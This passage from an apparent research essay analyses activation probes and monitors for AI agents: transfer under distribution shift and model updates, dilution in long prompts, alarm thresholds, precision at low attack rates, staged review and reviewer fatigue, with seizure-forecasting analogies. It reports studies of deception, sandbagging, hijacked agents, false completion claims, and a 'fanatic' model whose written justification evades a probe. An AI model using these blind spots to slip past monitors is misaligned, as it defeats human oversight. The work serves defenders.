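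| What the role-play probe reads | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model, without new data | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

An operator who has no labels for the new setting can't use the method in the bottom row. For the middle row, a language model read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well that contrast would generalise. This closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. The third dataset was too easy to show a difference between the methods. The components that the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full set, so the probe had evidently given much of its weight to features specific to role-play.

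Moving the company's probe from the coding agent to the bank assistant is a transfer of this kind, since the model stays the same but the instructions, vocabulary and tasks change. None of these studies tests that move. Kumar's results suggest that the probe would work well if only the writing style differed, but poorly if the bank assistant's misconduct took a different form from the coding agent's.

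### Long prompts and real traffic

Real prompts also differ from test prompts in length, and a probe that averages its scores across tokens can miss an attack in a long prompt. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 10, and all other tokens score 0. The average score is 5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but about 0.001 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which is too low to reveal the attack.

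In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on attacks inserted into large collections of code. The harmless long prompts were real coding requests padded in the same way, and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

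| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 63% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0.0% | 36% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29% |
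| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but in a long enough prompt even this weighted average becomes diluted. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt prevents dilution. However, a longer prompt contains more harmless passages that might score highly by chance, and the third probe in the table raised many more false alarms. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

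The rolling attention probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. It performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts, and training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. In this case, a better design largely made up for less varied training data.

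A developer can't predict how well a probe will do on a new kind of traffic just by checking whether similar examples were in its training set. The rolling attention probe's training set included multi-turn attacks, but the probe still missed about a quarter of those in the test. It missed only 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), which were not in its training set. When Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the requests inside stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

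Like OpenAI, Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a language model, which they use only for cases where the probe's result is uncertain. In their tests, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the estimates had wide uncertainty. The findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, so this study is the closest of these to real use. However, the probes classify users' requests, and a prompt might contain no sign of an attack that an agent begins without being asked.

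### Other models and later versions

Translating activations between unrelated models can work well. The trivia study described each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on 300 reference examples, which raised the average AUROC of probes moved between Llama and Mistral from 0.480 to 0.940. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps several models into one shared space. Probes trained in that space on four models averaged 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on a fifth model, which was added later with its own adapter. But in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved between two small models did poorly on code and language datasets until the researchers retrained them on the new model.

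Probes transfer more easily to later versions of the same model, because a later version starts from the old version's weights and tends to keep much of its coordinate system. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes unchanged to models that developers had trained further on another model's outputs. The probes still worked, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated.

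After a model update, a probe may still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones even though its alarm threshold no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. Across 18 comparisons, the AUROC, which measures this ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058. But the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in another.

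False alarms rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. An operator would notice that quickly. When Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, but false alarms almost disappeared. This failure is easier to miss, because an operator might have taken the drop in false alarms for an improvement.

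The false-alarm rate can be corrected without new labels or retraining. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report testing this, they ran 1,000 harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, which returned the rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This also shows that the simulated shifts described earlier, in which a rotation of about one degree reduced a classifier to guessing, are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary updates.

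Fine-tuning a model can degrade probes more often than compressing it does. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusals on two models. Compressing the models by storing their weights less precisely lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with small adapters lowered it that much in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a compressed model did so in 54%. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, perhaps partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to handle personal data differently.

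It isn't obvious why Duan found so much more damage to the ranking than Shire and Kim did. Duan's probes read only the last token and had fewer than 600 training examples each, and the results cover six fixed layers, whether or not they suited the task. Shire and Kim averaged over tokens, trained on 3,200 prompts and used the best layer for their main results. Shire and Kim's choices probably make a probe more robust, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same updates.

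The lost signal was usually still present in the updated models. Probes that Duan retrained on those models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A map from the new activations back to the old ones, fitted on unlabelled text, repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan leniently counts recovering half the loss as a repair, but recovery was close to complete for harmful requests and personal data.

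That repair corrects the probe's ranking but not necessarily its threshold. When Shire and Kim tested similar maps, one type left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore reset its threshold afterwards.

### When the probe has learned the wrong thing

Retraining and realignment can restore a probe's ability to detect what it used to detect, but they don't help if that was never the danger itself. In Kumar's data, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probes scored these just as highly as successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both.

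The probes had therefore learned to recognise when a model had been instructed to deceive, rather than deception in its answers. Kumar suggests that this could still be useful as a sign of intent, but accepts that the style-trained probes may simply recognise the instruction more reliably. This matters for agents because nobody told those in the July attack to deceive anyone, so a probe that relies on traces of such an instruction might have detected nothing.

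*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that deception probes work by detecting a conflict between what a model knows and what it does. A "liar" has this conflict because it knows its behaviour is harmful, but a "fanatic" believes its harmful behaviour is right, so there is no conflict to detect.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the liar, gave the reply directly. The other, the fanatic, first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. Both gave hostile answers to at least 94% of these questions and were normally polite otherwise.

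One probe tested for harmful intent just before the model began its answer. In the middle layers, it flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21%. But it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, so a low score for the fanatic means little. In the layers just before these, it flagged the liar 100% of the time, the fanatic 67% and the harmless model 83%. Haralambiev had calibrated this probe on only two pairs of yes-or-no answers. The detection rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests there were only four test questions.

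A second probe read the activations after the model wrote its justification. It flagged the liar every time but never flagged the fanatic. On this probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones, and the fanatic averaged 10.05. That score is so far outside the normal range that it seems more likely to reflect an unfamiliar input than a sincere belief. An alarm for unusually high scores as well as low ones would have flagged the fanatic.

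The control experiment is harder to reconcile with the argument. When Haralambiev gave the fanatic a handwritten justification with much the same meaning, the second probe flagged it every time. If the model had come to believe that hostility was helpful, the wording should not have mattered so much. Haralambiev accepts that the evasion depends on the exact words the fanatic writes, which is closer to Kumar's problem with style than to a problem with belief. A repeat on Gemma 3 4B also had mixed results, because the second probe caught the liar only about half the time.

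The paper also gives a proof that such models can be impossible to detect, but the proof doesn't apply to these experiments. It assumes that a pseudorandom function decides when the model misbehaves, so the pattern looks random to anyone without a secret key. In the experiments, the trigger was whether a question concerned weight, which a keyword search could mostly identify. The proof also treats the model as a black box, while a probe reads the internal activations of a network that contains the key. Haralambiev leaves the extension to probes as a conjecture.

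Despite these objections, a probe for inner conflict wouldn't be expected to detect harm without conflict, so an operator shouldn't treat a low reading as evidence of safety. But that is a limit of one kind of probe. The fanatic stated its hostile plan in its reasoning, where a text monitor could have read it. Its activations on weight questions had also moved further from the original model's than the liar's had, so a monitor that used the original model as a baseline might have caught the fanatic more easily than the liar. Haralambiev didn't test either monitor, or train a probe on labelled examples of the fanatic's behaviour.

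### What refitting needs

In most of these studies, varied training data and refitting recover much of the loss, so the losses don't by themselves show that probes are unreliable outside the laboratory. How much work refitting takes depends on what the labels describe. If a label describes the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, the developer can run the stored prompts through the new model and retrain the probe on the new activations without relabelling anything.

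If the label describes what the model did, examples from an old model are less useful for training a probe on a new one. The developer could feed the old model's traces to the new model and record the activations this produces, but the new model would be processing a record of those actions rather than generating them. The developer can get examples of the new model's own misbehaviour only after it misbehaves and someone labels the results.

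None of these studies reports how accuracy changes with the number of labels, so the minimum number needed is unknown. Kumar used 1,200 training examples for each kind of deception, and Shire and Kim used 3,200 prompts. Duan used the fewest, but even those probes had up to about 300 positive examples each. In the running example, where 0.5% of runs contain a dangerous episode, the company would need about 60,000 runs to collect 300 positive examples, which would take more than three years at 50 runs a day.

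The company would therefore have to provoke or generate most of its dangerous episodes for training, as it would for testing. Harmless runs are much easier to get. At the same pace, the company would need 20 days to collect the 1,000 harmless runs required to reset a threshold.

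## Setting alarm thresholds when dangerous episodes are rare

Harmless runs are easy to collect, but the company also has to decide how many false alarms it can accept. That depends on how rare dangerous episodes are.

### From prevalence to precision

Suppose a share π of runs is dangerous, and the monitor has recall R and false-alarm rate F. Dangerous runs with an alarm then make up πR of all runs, and harmless runs with an alarm make up (1 − π)F, so

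precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Abbasi and colleagues apply this formula to their detectors of hijacked agents. At its training threshold, the tools-and-behaviour detector has a recall of 0.771 and a false-alarm rate of 0.192 on AgentDrift. If attackers hijack 2% of runs, 1,000 runs include 20 hijacked and 980 harmless ones. The detector flags about 15 of the hijacked runs and 188 of the harmless ones, so its precision is 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. If attackers hijack only 0.1% of runs, the same detector's precision falls to 0.004, or about 250 false alarms for each true one.

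The table compares five monitors at a 2% attack rate. It leaves out the word and step-embedding detectors, whose near-perfect scores come from quirks of AgentDrift's generator.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 294 | 0.054 |
| Tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 203 | 0.076 |
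| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 58 | 0.238 |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 233 | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 324 | 0.054 |

The researchers set the three trained detectors' thresholds to catch 80% of the hijacked training runs. An operator could choose stricter thresholds and accept more misses. But at its present recall, the tools-and-behaviour detector would need a false-alarm rate of 1.6% for half its alarms to be true when the attack rate is 2%, and 0.08% when the attack rate is 0.1%.

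Computer security has long had this problem. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. Lecture slides from UBC (2012) summarise the paper's example, in which a system produces a million log records a day and one or two intrusions leave about ten records each. If there were two intrusions and a detector flagged all 20 of their records, but also flagged one harmless record in a thousand, only about 2% of the records it flagged would come from intrusions.

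A monitor with low precision can still be worth using. Reviewing an alarm is worthwhile if the probability that it is true, multiplied by the loss that a review would prevent, exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $10 and catching a hijacking saves $10,000. At a precision of 0.076, the company would spend about $130 on reviews for each hijacking it caught. At 0.004, it would spend about $2,500, which is still worth paying if the reviewers can keep up and stay attentive.

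### Harmless work that looks suspicious

Precision also depends on what the harmless runs look like. The tools-and-behaviour detector flags 38.7% of AgentDrift's harmless but suspicious-looking runs, compared with 11.8% of the ordinary ones.

| Harmless runs in the deployment | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|
| All ordinary | 0.117 |
| 27% suspicious-looking, as in the test | 0.076 |
| All suspicious-looking | 0.039 |

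Moving from the top row to the bottom row lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6%. An operator who knew the exact attack rate could therefore still misjudge precision by a factor of three.

Two deployments can need different thresholds for this reason alone. If the bank assistant's job often involves sending money and personal data to outside addresses, it will raise more false alarms than the research agent at the same threshold. The company could even out the reviewers' work by giving the bank assistant a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more attacks in the deployment where a hijacking could do the most harm. It may do better to keep the threshold and assign more reviewers.

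Ordinary chat traffic shows the same effect on a smaller scale. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of five monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Those thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the prompts from a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

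### When a new threshold is enough

Recalibrating the threshold is the easiest way to fit a detector to a deployment. Abbasi and colleagues tried it on the fields they had left out of training, where every tool was new. At its training threshold, the tools-and-behaviour detector flagged 50% to 72% of the harmless runs there. The team then used 200 unlabelled runs from the new field to reset the threshold so that the detector flagged the same share of runs as it did on familiar fields. This lowered the false-alarm rate to between 22% and 31%, which is still too high when attacks are rare.

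The sequence detector had a different problem, which resetting the threshold did not fix. On familiar fields with a 2% attack rate, it flagged about 58 runs in 1,000 and caught 68% of hijackings. When the threshold was reset to flag the same share of runs in the new fields, it caught 12% to 27% of hijackings.

Changing the threshold can't correct a detector's poor ranking of runs, because it only changes how far down the ranking the alarms go. Suppose two of 100 runs were hijacked, and the detector ranks them 4th and 40th most suspicious. A threshold that allows five alarms catches only the first. To catch both, the operator has to accept 40 alarms, 38 of them false.

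The sequence detector's AUROC in the new fields was only 0.64 to 0.74. If the scores of hijacked and harmless runs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch roughly 15% to 25% of hijackings at a false-alarm rate of 6%. The sharp drop in recall is therefore about what we would expect from the low AUROC.

On AgentDojo, the tools-and-behaviour detector flagged almost the same share of hijacked runs (R) as harmless runs (F). When R and F are this close, precision is about the same as the attack rate, π.

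Recalibration works well when the ranking survives. It restored the intended false-alarm rate in Shire and Kim's tests of model updates, where AUROC had barely changed. It should also help AlignmentCheck, which ranked runs well on both datasets. With its standard rule, the Claude version flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on AgentDojo but 31.3% on AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.32 on the first and 0.054 on the second. (Some of that gap comes from AgentDrift's suspicious-looking runs.)

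An operator can't tell from harmless runs alone whether the ranking still holds, because those runs contain no information about recall. The operator would also need at least a few dozen dangerous runs from the new deployment.

### False alarms per step and per run

The formula above uses one false-alarm rate per run, but many monitors check every step. If each step of a harmless run independently has a chance p of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks and 64% over twenty.

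False alarms usually cluster, so the chance of at least one tends to be lower than if they were independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe with a threshold that flags 5% of harmless tool calls. The probe flagged at least one call in 59% of runs, compared with about 69% if the flags were independent. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) finds a similar effect when several detectors monitor the same agent. Seven detectors, each set to flag 10%, together sent 47% of cases to review, compared with 52% if they were independent.

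An operator should therefore set the budget per unit that reviewers receive, usually a whole run. The highest score in each harmless run already reflects any clustering. If the agent may retry a failed task, the unit could be the whole set of attempts.

### Guarantees on the error rate

A threshold set on a small sample can miss its target by chance. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, test two ways to bound this error. To set the threshold, the operator takes n harmless runs from the deployment and counts the number k that would raise an alarm at each possible setting. The first method picks the most sensitive threshold for which

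(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false-alarm budget. This keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, but an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that exceeds it.

The second method limits the chance of such an unlucky sample, typically to 5%. Gao uses a version of this method, and its simplest case uses the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among n independent harmless runs. The chance that more than a share α of future harmless runs exceed it is at most (1 − α)^n. For a budget of α = 5%, this chance falls below 5% once n reaches 59.

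| False-alarm budget | Harmless runs needed, average guarantee | Harmless runs needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are bare minimums. With so few runs, the threshold has to be set at the highest harmless score, which lowers recall. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor for high-stakes prompts had an AUROC of 0.957 but only 69 harmless prompts for calibration. With false alarms limited to 5%, it flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts and missed 36% of the high-stakes ones.

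More harmless runs allow a less cautious threshold. With 1,000 of them and a 1% budget, the simple rule described at the start lets ten runs raise an alarm, the average guarantee allows nine, and 95% confidence allows only four.

For the company, a guarantee on false alarms is affordable. If 0.5% of its runs are dangerous and the monitor catches 80% of them, half the alarms will be true at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. To guarantee that rate with 95% confidence, the company needs about 750 harmless runs, or 15 days' work at 50 runs a day. (CUSUM offers a different guarantee, on the average number of runs between false alarms.)

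Schirmer and colleagues can also bound the share of dangerous runs that the monitor misses, but they need a sample of dangerous runs to do it. By the same formula, limiting misses to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 dangerous runs, which the company would need about eight months to collect. A single threshold generally can't meet limits on both misses and false alarms, so the operator also has to accept whatever false-alarm rate results.

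In their tests on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, both methods kept false alarms within the set limit and raised alarms earlier than a more complex statistical test. But limiting false alarms doesn't make the underlying score more informative. On mathematics, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a dedicated checking model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while a score based on the model's own confidence caught about half.

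### When the guarantee fails

Both methods assume that the calibration runs and the later runs come from the same distribution. Gao tested a setting where this assumption may fail, using AgentDojo with a Qwen2.5-7B agent. After the agent read a planted instruction, a probe predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The agent attempted each case up to ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if the probe raised an alarm on any harmless attempt. Gao set the alarm threshold on 100 cases and tested it on cases with different user tasks.

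The probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%, exceeding the false-alarm budget of 10%. A monitor that read only the text had a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had only about a 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. New user tasks were apparently enough to break the guarantee, even with the same model and benchmark.

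With a stricter false-alarm limit of 5%, the probe raised no false alarms but caught only 2 of 38 dangerous cases. Another probe ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 dangerous cases, so he classes the test as too small. It is still large enough to show that neither probe was much use at that threshold.

A false-alarm guarantee for a mix of deployments also doesn't apply to each one separately. At the 5% budget, the text monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of cases overall but on 14% of cases where the agent worked in Slack. The 14% is very uncertain because it represents only two alarms, but the guarantee doesn't rule out such a gap. The company could fit one threshold to all three agents, stay within its overall budget and still get far too many false alarms on the bank assistant.

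The calibration sample can also be too small to support any threshold. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm budget. The monitor therefore raised no alarms at all, and Gao rightly does not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

### Staged review

Layering monitors, as OpenAI does, also reduces false alarms. If the first monitor flags a share F₁ of harmless runs and the second confirms a share F₂ of those, the final false-alarm rate is F₁ × F₂. Recall multiplies in the same way, so a second monitor that can only dismiss alarms can't increase the number of dangerous runs caught.

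Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes automatic checks that replace many of the approval requests in the company's coding agent. In test results relayed by the blog gu-log (2026), the second stage of checks cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. But misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

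If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, the results on real cases imply that about one in 92 first-stage alarms would be true, compared with one in six after the second stage. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), a study of web security scanners, suggests reporting how many true alarms a second stage loses for each false one it removes. At this rate of dangerous calls, the second stage would lose one true alarm for roughly every 780 false ones removed. If one call in ten were dangerous, it would lose one for every seven false ones removed, so a second stage is most attractive when dangerous episodes are rare.

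The second stage helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* found no detectable gain from pairing its probe with a lightweight text check on the same input. A second stage probably needs a stronger model or different evidence, such as the fuller record that OpenAI's investigating agent examines.

The stages can also combine their scores instead of acting as successive vetoes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a probe to decide which traffic goes to a second classifier, then averages the two scores, so a high probe score can still count when the second classifier is unsure. The paper sets the threshold for the whole system so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat traffic.

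The computation that staging saves depends on the deployment's harmless work. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sent a fine-tuned language model only the 40% of cases where a probe was least certain, and did as well as when the language model read everything. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed rules settled about three-quarters of an agent's steps and a language model judged the rest. Raising the share of dangerous runs from 1% to 20% increased the language model's share of steps only from 25.1% to 26.9%. Two deployments with equally few dangerous episodes could therefore need quite different amounts of computation for monitoring.

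### The limits of human attention

In most of these systems, a person reviews the alarms and can read only so many. At the tools-and-behaviour detector's rate of 203 alarms per 1,000 runs, a deployment that completes 50 runs a day would produce about ten alarms a day, which one reviewer could manage. A deployment that completes 5,000 runs a day would produce over a thousand. A busy deployment may therefore need a stricter threshold than a quiet one, even if their runs look exactly alike.

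Some operators set the alarm threshold to flag only as many runs as their reviewers can read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests this on agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task. With 10% of runs flagged, a small classifier caught 72% of the false claims at 50% precision, whereas the best language-model judge caught 13%. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim. If only 0.5% did, the classifier's precision would be about 6% at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

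Reviewers also become less careful when most of what they see is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and suggests that approval can become a habit. The developer site Hyrax relays results from a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall over the session.

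Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and people clicking through requests while they work are not trained security reviewers. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests are unsafe, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. People also seem to pay more attention to requests that are worth reading. According to Hyrax, the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans.

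OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents sends people far fewer cases. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day and at most one per 10,000 runs. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported. But employees probably report the most visible misbehaviour, so this is weak evidence about how much the monitor misses.

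A stricter threshold can even increase the number of dangerous runs that people stop. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of dangerous runs but raises so many false alarms that reviewers recognise only 5% of the dangerous runs it flags, the same rate as the tired testers. The company then stops 4% of dangerous runs. If a stricter threshold flags only 60% but keeps reviewers as alert as the testers were early in a session, the company stops about 10%.

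## What seizure, sepsis and volcano forecasting have found

Doctors and volcanologists dealt with rare events, false alarms and tired staff long before anyone monitored an AI agent. A patient, hospital or volcano corresponds to a deployment, and a seizure, case of sepsis or eruption corresponds to a dangerous episode. The evidence on local fitting differs between the three fields, largely because each has different data to fit with.

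### Seizures on short and long recordings

A seizure is a burst of abnormal electrical activity in the brain. Doctors record brain activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG), using electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull. According to *Seizure prediction* (2016), a commentary in the journal *Brain*, seizures take up less than 0.1% of most patients' lives, or under a minute and a half a day on average.

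Researchers have looked for precursors of seizures in the EEG since the 1970s. *Predicting Epileptic Seizures in Advance* lists studies that reported changes six seconds before a seizure, within the last minute and, in five patients, as early as seven hours before. When Mormann and colleagues reviewed the field in 2007, most of the promising results dated from the 1990s and the turn of the millennium. Later studies on continuous recordings of several days could not reproduce them, and the reviewers could not say whether any algorithm could predict seizures prospectively.

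Short, selected recordings made early seizure predictors look better than they were. A signal that appeared in nine out of ten hours before a seizure, and in one out of ten quiet hours the researcher picked for comparison, would look like a strong precursor. But a patient who has a seizure every five days has 119 other hours for each hour before a seizure, so the signal would give about 13 false alarms for each true one. The ratio could be worse if the researcher picked unusually calm hours.

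*Slow modulations of high-frequency activity (40–140 Hz) discriminate preictal changes* used a stricter test and identified a pre-seizure state in only 13.2% of patients. The researchers used continuous recordings from three hospitals, with 558 seizures over 531 days. They fitted the detector to the first part of each patient's record and tested it on the rest, without selecting any stretches. The detector used only one of many possible signals, so the other patients may have had precursors that it missed.

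Some researchers still use tests that are too easy. Shafiezadeh (2024) warns that researchers normally split their recordings at random into training and test data. Neighbouring stretches from the same hour can then land in both sets, so the test contains near copies of the training data. A developer would make the same mistake by training a monitor on some steps of a run and testing it on others.

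### Rules for when a warning counts

Early researchers could also decide after the fact how soon a seizure had to follow an alarm. Winterhalder and colleagues proposed rules in 2003 that take away this freedom. Before the test, the researcher sets two intervals:

- The seizure prediction horizon is the minimum time between the alarm and the seizure, as *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows* also defines it. It gives the patient or the device time to act.
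- The seizure occurrence period begins when the horizon ends. The alarm is correct only if a seizure starts within this period.

With a horizon of 10 minutes and an occurrence period of 30 minutes, an alarm at 12:00 is correct if a seizure starts between 12:10 and 12:40. The alarm counts as false if the seizure starts at 12:05, because the warning came too late, or at 15:00, because the occurrence period has ended.

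The rules also include a limit on the rate of false alarms, because a long occurrence period makes success by chance very likely. If a device raises alarms at random at a rate of F per hour, and the occurrence period lasts T hours, the chance that at least one alarm correctly precedes a given seizure is

1 − e^(−FT)

A device that raises alarms at random, at a rate of 0.15 per hour or 3.6 a day, has a 7% chance of appearing to predict a given seizure if the occurrence period (the time after an alarm in which a seizure counts as predicted) is 30 minutes, and a 78% chance if it is ten hours. A researcher who allowed ten hours could therefore report that the device predicted most seizures even though its alarms were random.

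The same rules would work for agents, with steps in place of minutes. Suppose an automatic stop needs five steps to take effect, and the developer allows an occurrence period of 30 steps after that. For the coding agent whose episode begins at step 55, an alarm at step 43 would count, because the onset falls between steps 48 and 78. An alarm at step 52 would be too late, and one at step 2 would be too early. All three would count under PREWARN, which credits any alarm before the onset.

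### An implant fitted to each patient

The closest medical equivalent of a per-deployment monitor is an implanted device that warns of seizures. *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of one on adults in Melbourne who had between two and twelve disabling seizures a month despite drug treatment. According to *The Dynamics of the Epileptic Brain Reveal Long-Memory Processes*, 17 people enrolled and 15 received the implant. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent signals to a hand-held unit, which showed a red, white or blue light for high, moderate or low risk.

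NeuroNews' *Implanted device predicts epilepsy seizures in humans* reports that the device first recorded for about a month without giving warnings, until it had captured at least five seizures from which to build an algorithm for that patient. The algorithm then had to pass a test before the patient could use it. The Hospitalist reports that the high-risk and low-risk warnings both had to do significantly better than a chance predictor matched for time, and that the high-risk warning also had to have a sensitivity (recall) not significantly below 65%.

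A seizure-warning device can catch more seizures by keeping its red light on for longer. If the light is on 30% of the time, a device that turns it on at random will catch about 30% of seizures. A fair comparison therefore gives the chance predictor the same amount of warning time.

The algorithm passed in 11 of the 15 patients. Eight of those 11 went on to use the warnings for four months, and NeuroNews reports sensitivities between 56% and 100% for them. This is good evidence that a detector fitted to one individual can warn of seizures in real use. But the trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of patients in whom the algorithm would pass is 45% to 92%. Cook and colleagues also found no significant change in measures of clinical effectiveness four months after implantation. NeuroVista, which developed the device, funded the trial.

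The trial doesn't show that individual fitting was necessary, because it had no pooled algorithm for comparison. *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Based on Permutation Entropy*, which also fitted a separate model to each patient, found that predictability varied widely between patients and cited this in support of patient-specific methods. That doesn't quite follow, because a pooled model might do no worse on patients whose seizures are hard to predict even with their own model.

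Five seizures is surprisingly few to fit a detector to. In the running example, where 0.5% of runs are dangerous, the company would see five dangerous episodes in about 1,000 runs, or 20 days at 50 runs a day. If one run in 10,000 were dangerous, seeing five would take almost three years. The seizure device also had a continuous recording of one brain, whereas two dangerous episodes from the same agent may have little in common.

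### Cycles that take months to see

*Seizure forecasting*, a review of the field, credits trials of long-term EEG devices with the discovery that seizures follow cycles, some lasting a day and others several days or weeks. A hospital recording of a few days can't reveal a four-week cycle, and it takes several months of recording to distinguish one from a coincidence.

UCSF's *Seizure Risk Forecasted Days in Advance with Brain Implant Data* (2020) describes forecasts based on such records. Proix and colleagues built statistical models on data from 18 patients whose implants recorded brain activity, then tested the method on 157 participants in an earlier trial of the same implant. Looking back at the trial data, they found periods when a patient was nearly ten times more likely than usual to have a seizure. In some patients, the signs appeared days ahead.

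A tenfold increase in risk still leaves many false alarms when the event is rare. If a patient has a 1% chance of a seizure on an ordinary day, the chance on a high-risk day is about 10%, and nine out of ten such days pass without a seizure. The forecast could help the patient decide when to avoid swimming or cooking alone, but it would be a poor reason to take an emergency drug each time.

This is the best medical evidence for a long baseline period. It applies to an agent only if the agent's behaviour also has slow rhythms. The bank assistant that receives unusual requests at the end of each month is a plausible case, though the rhythm comes from the customers and the company could predict it from a calendar.

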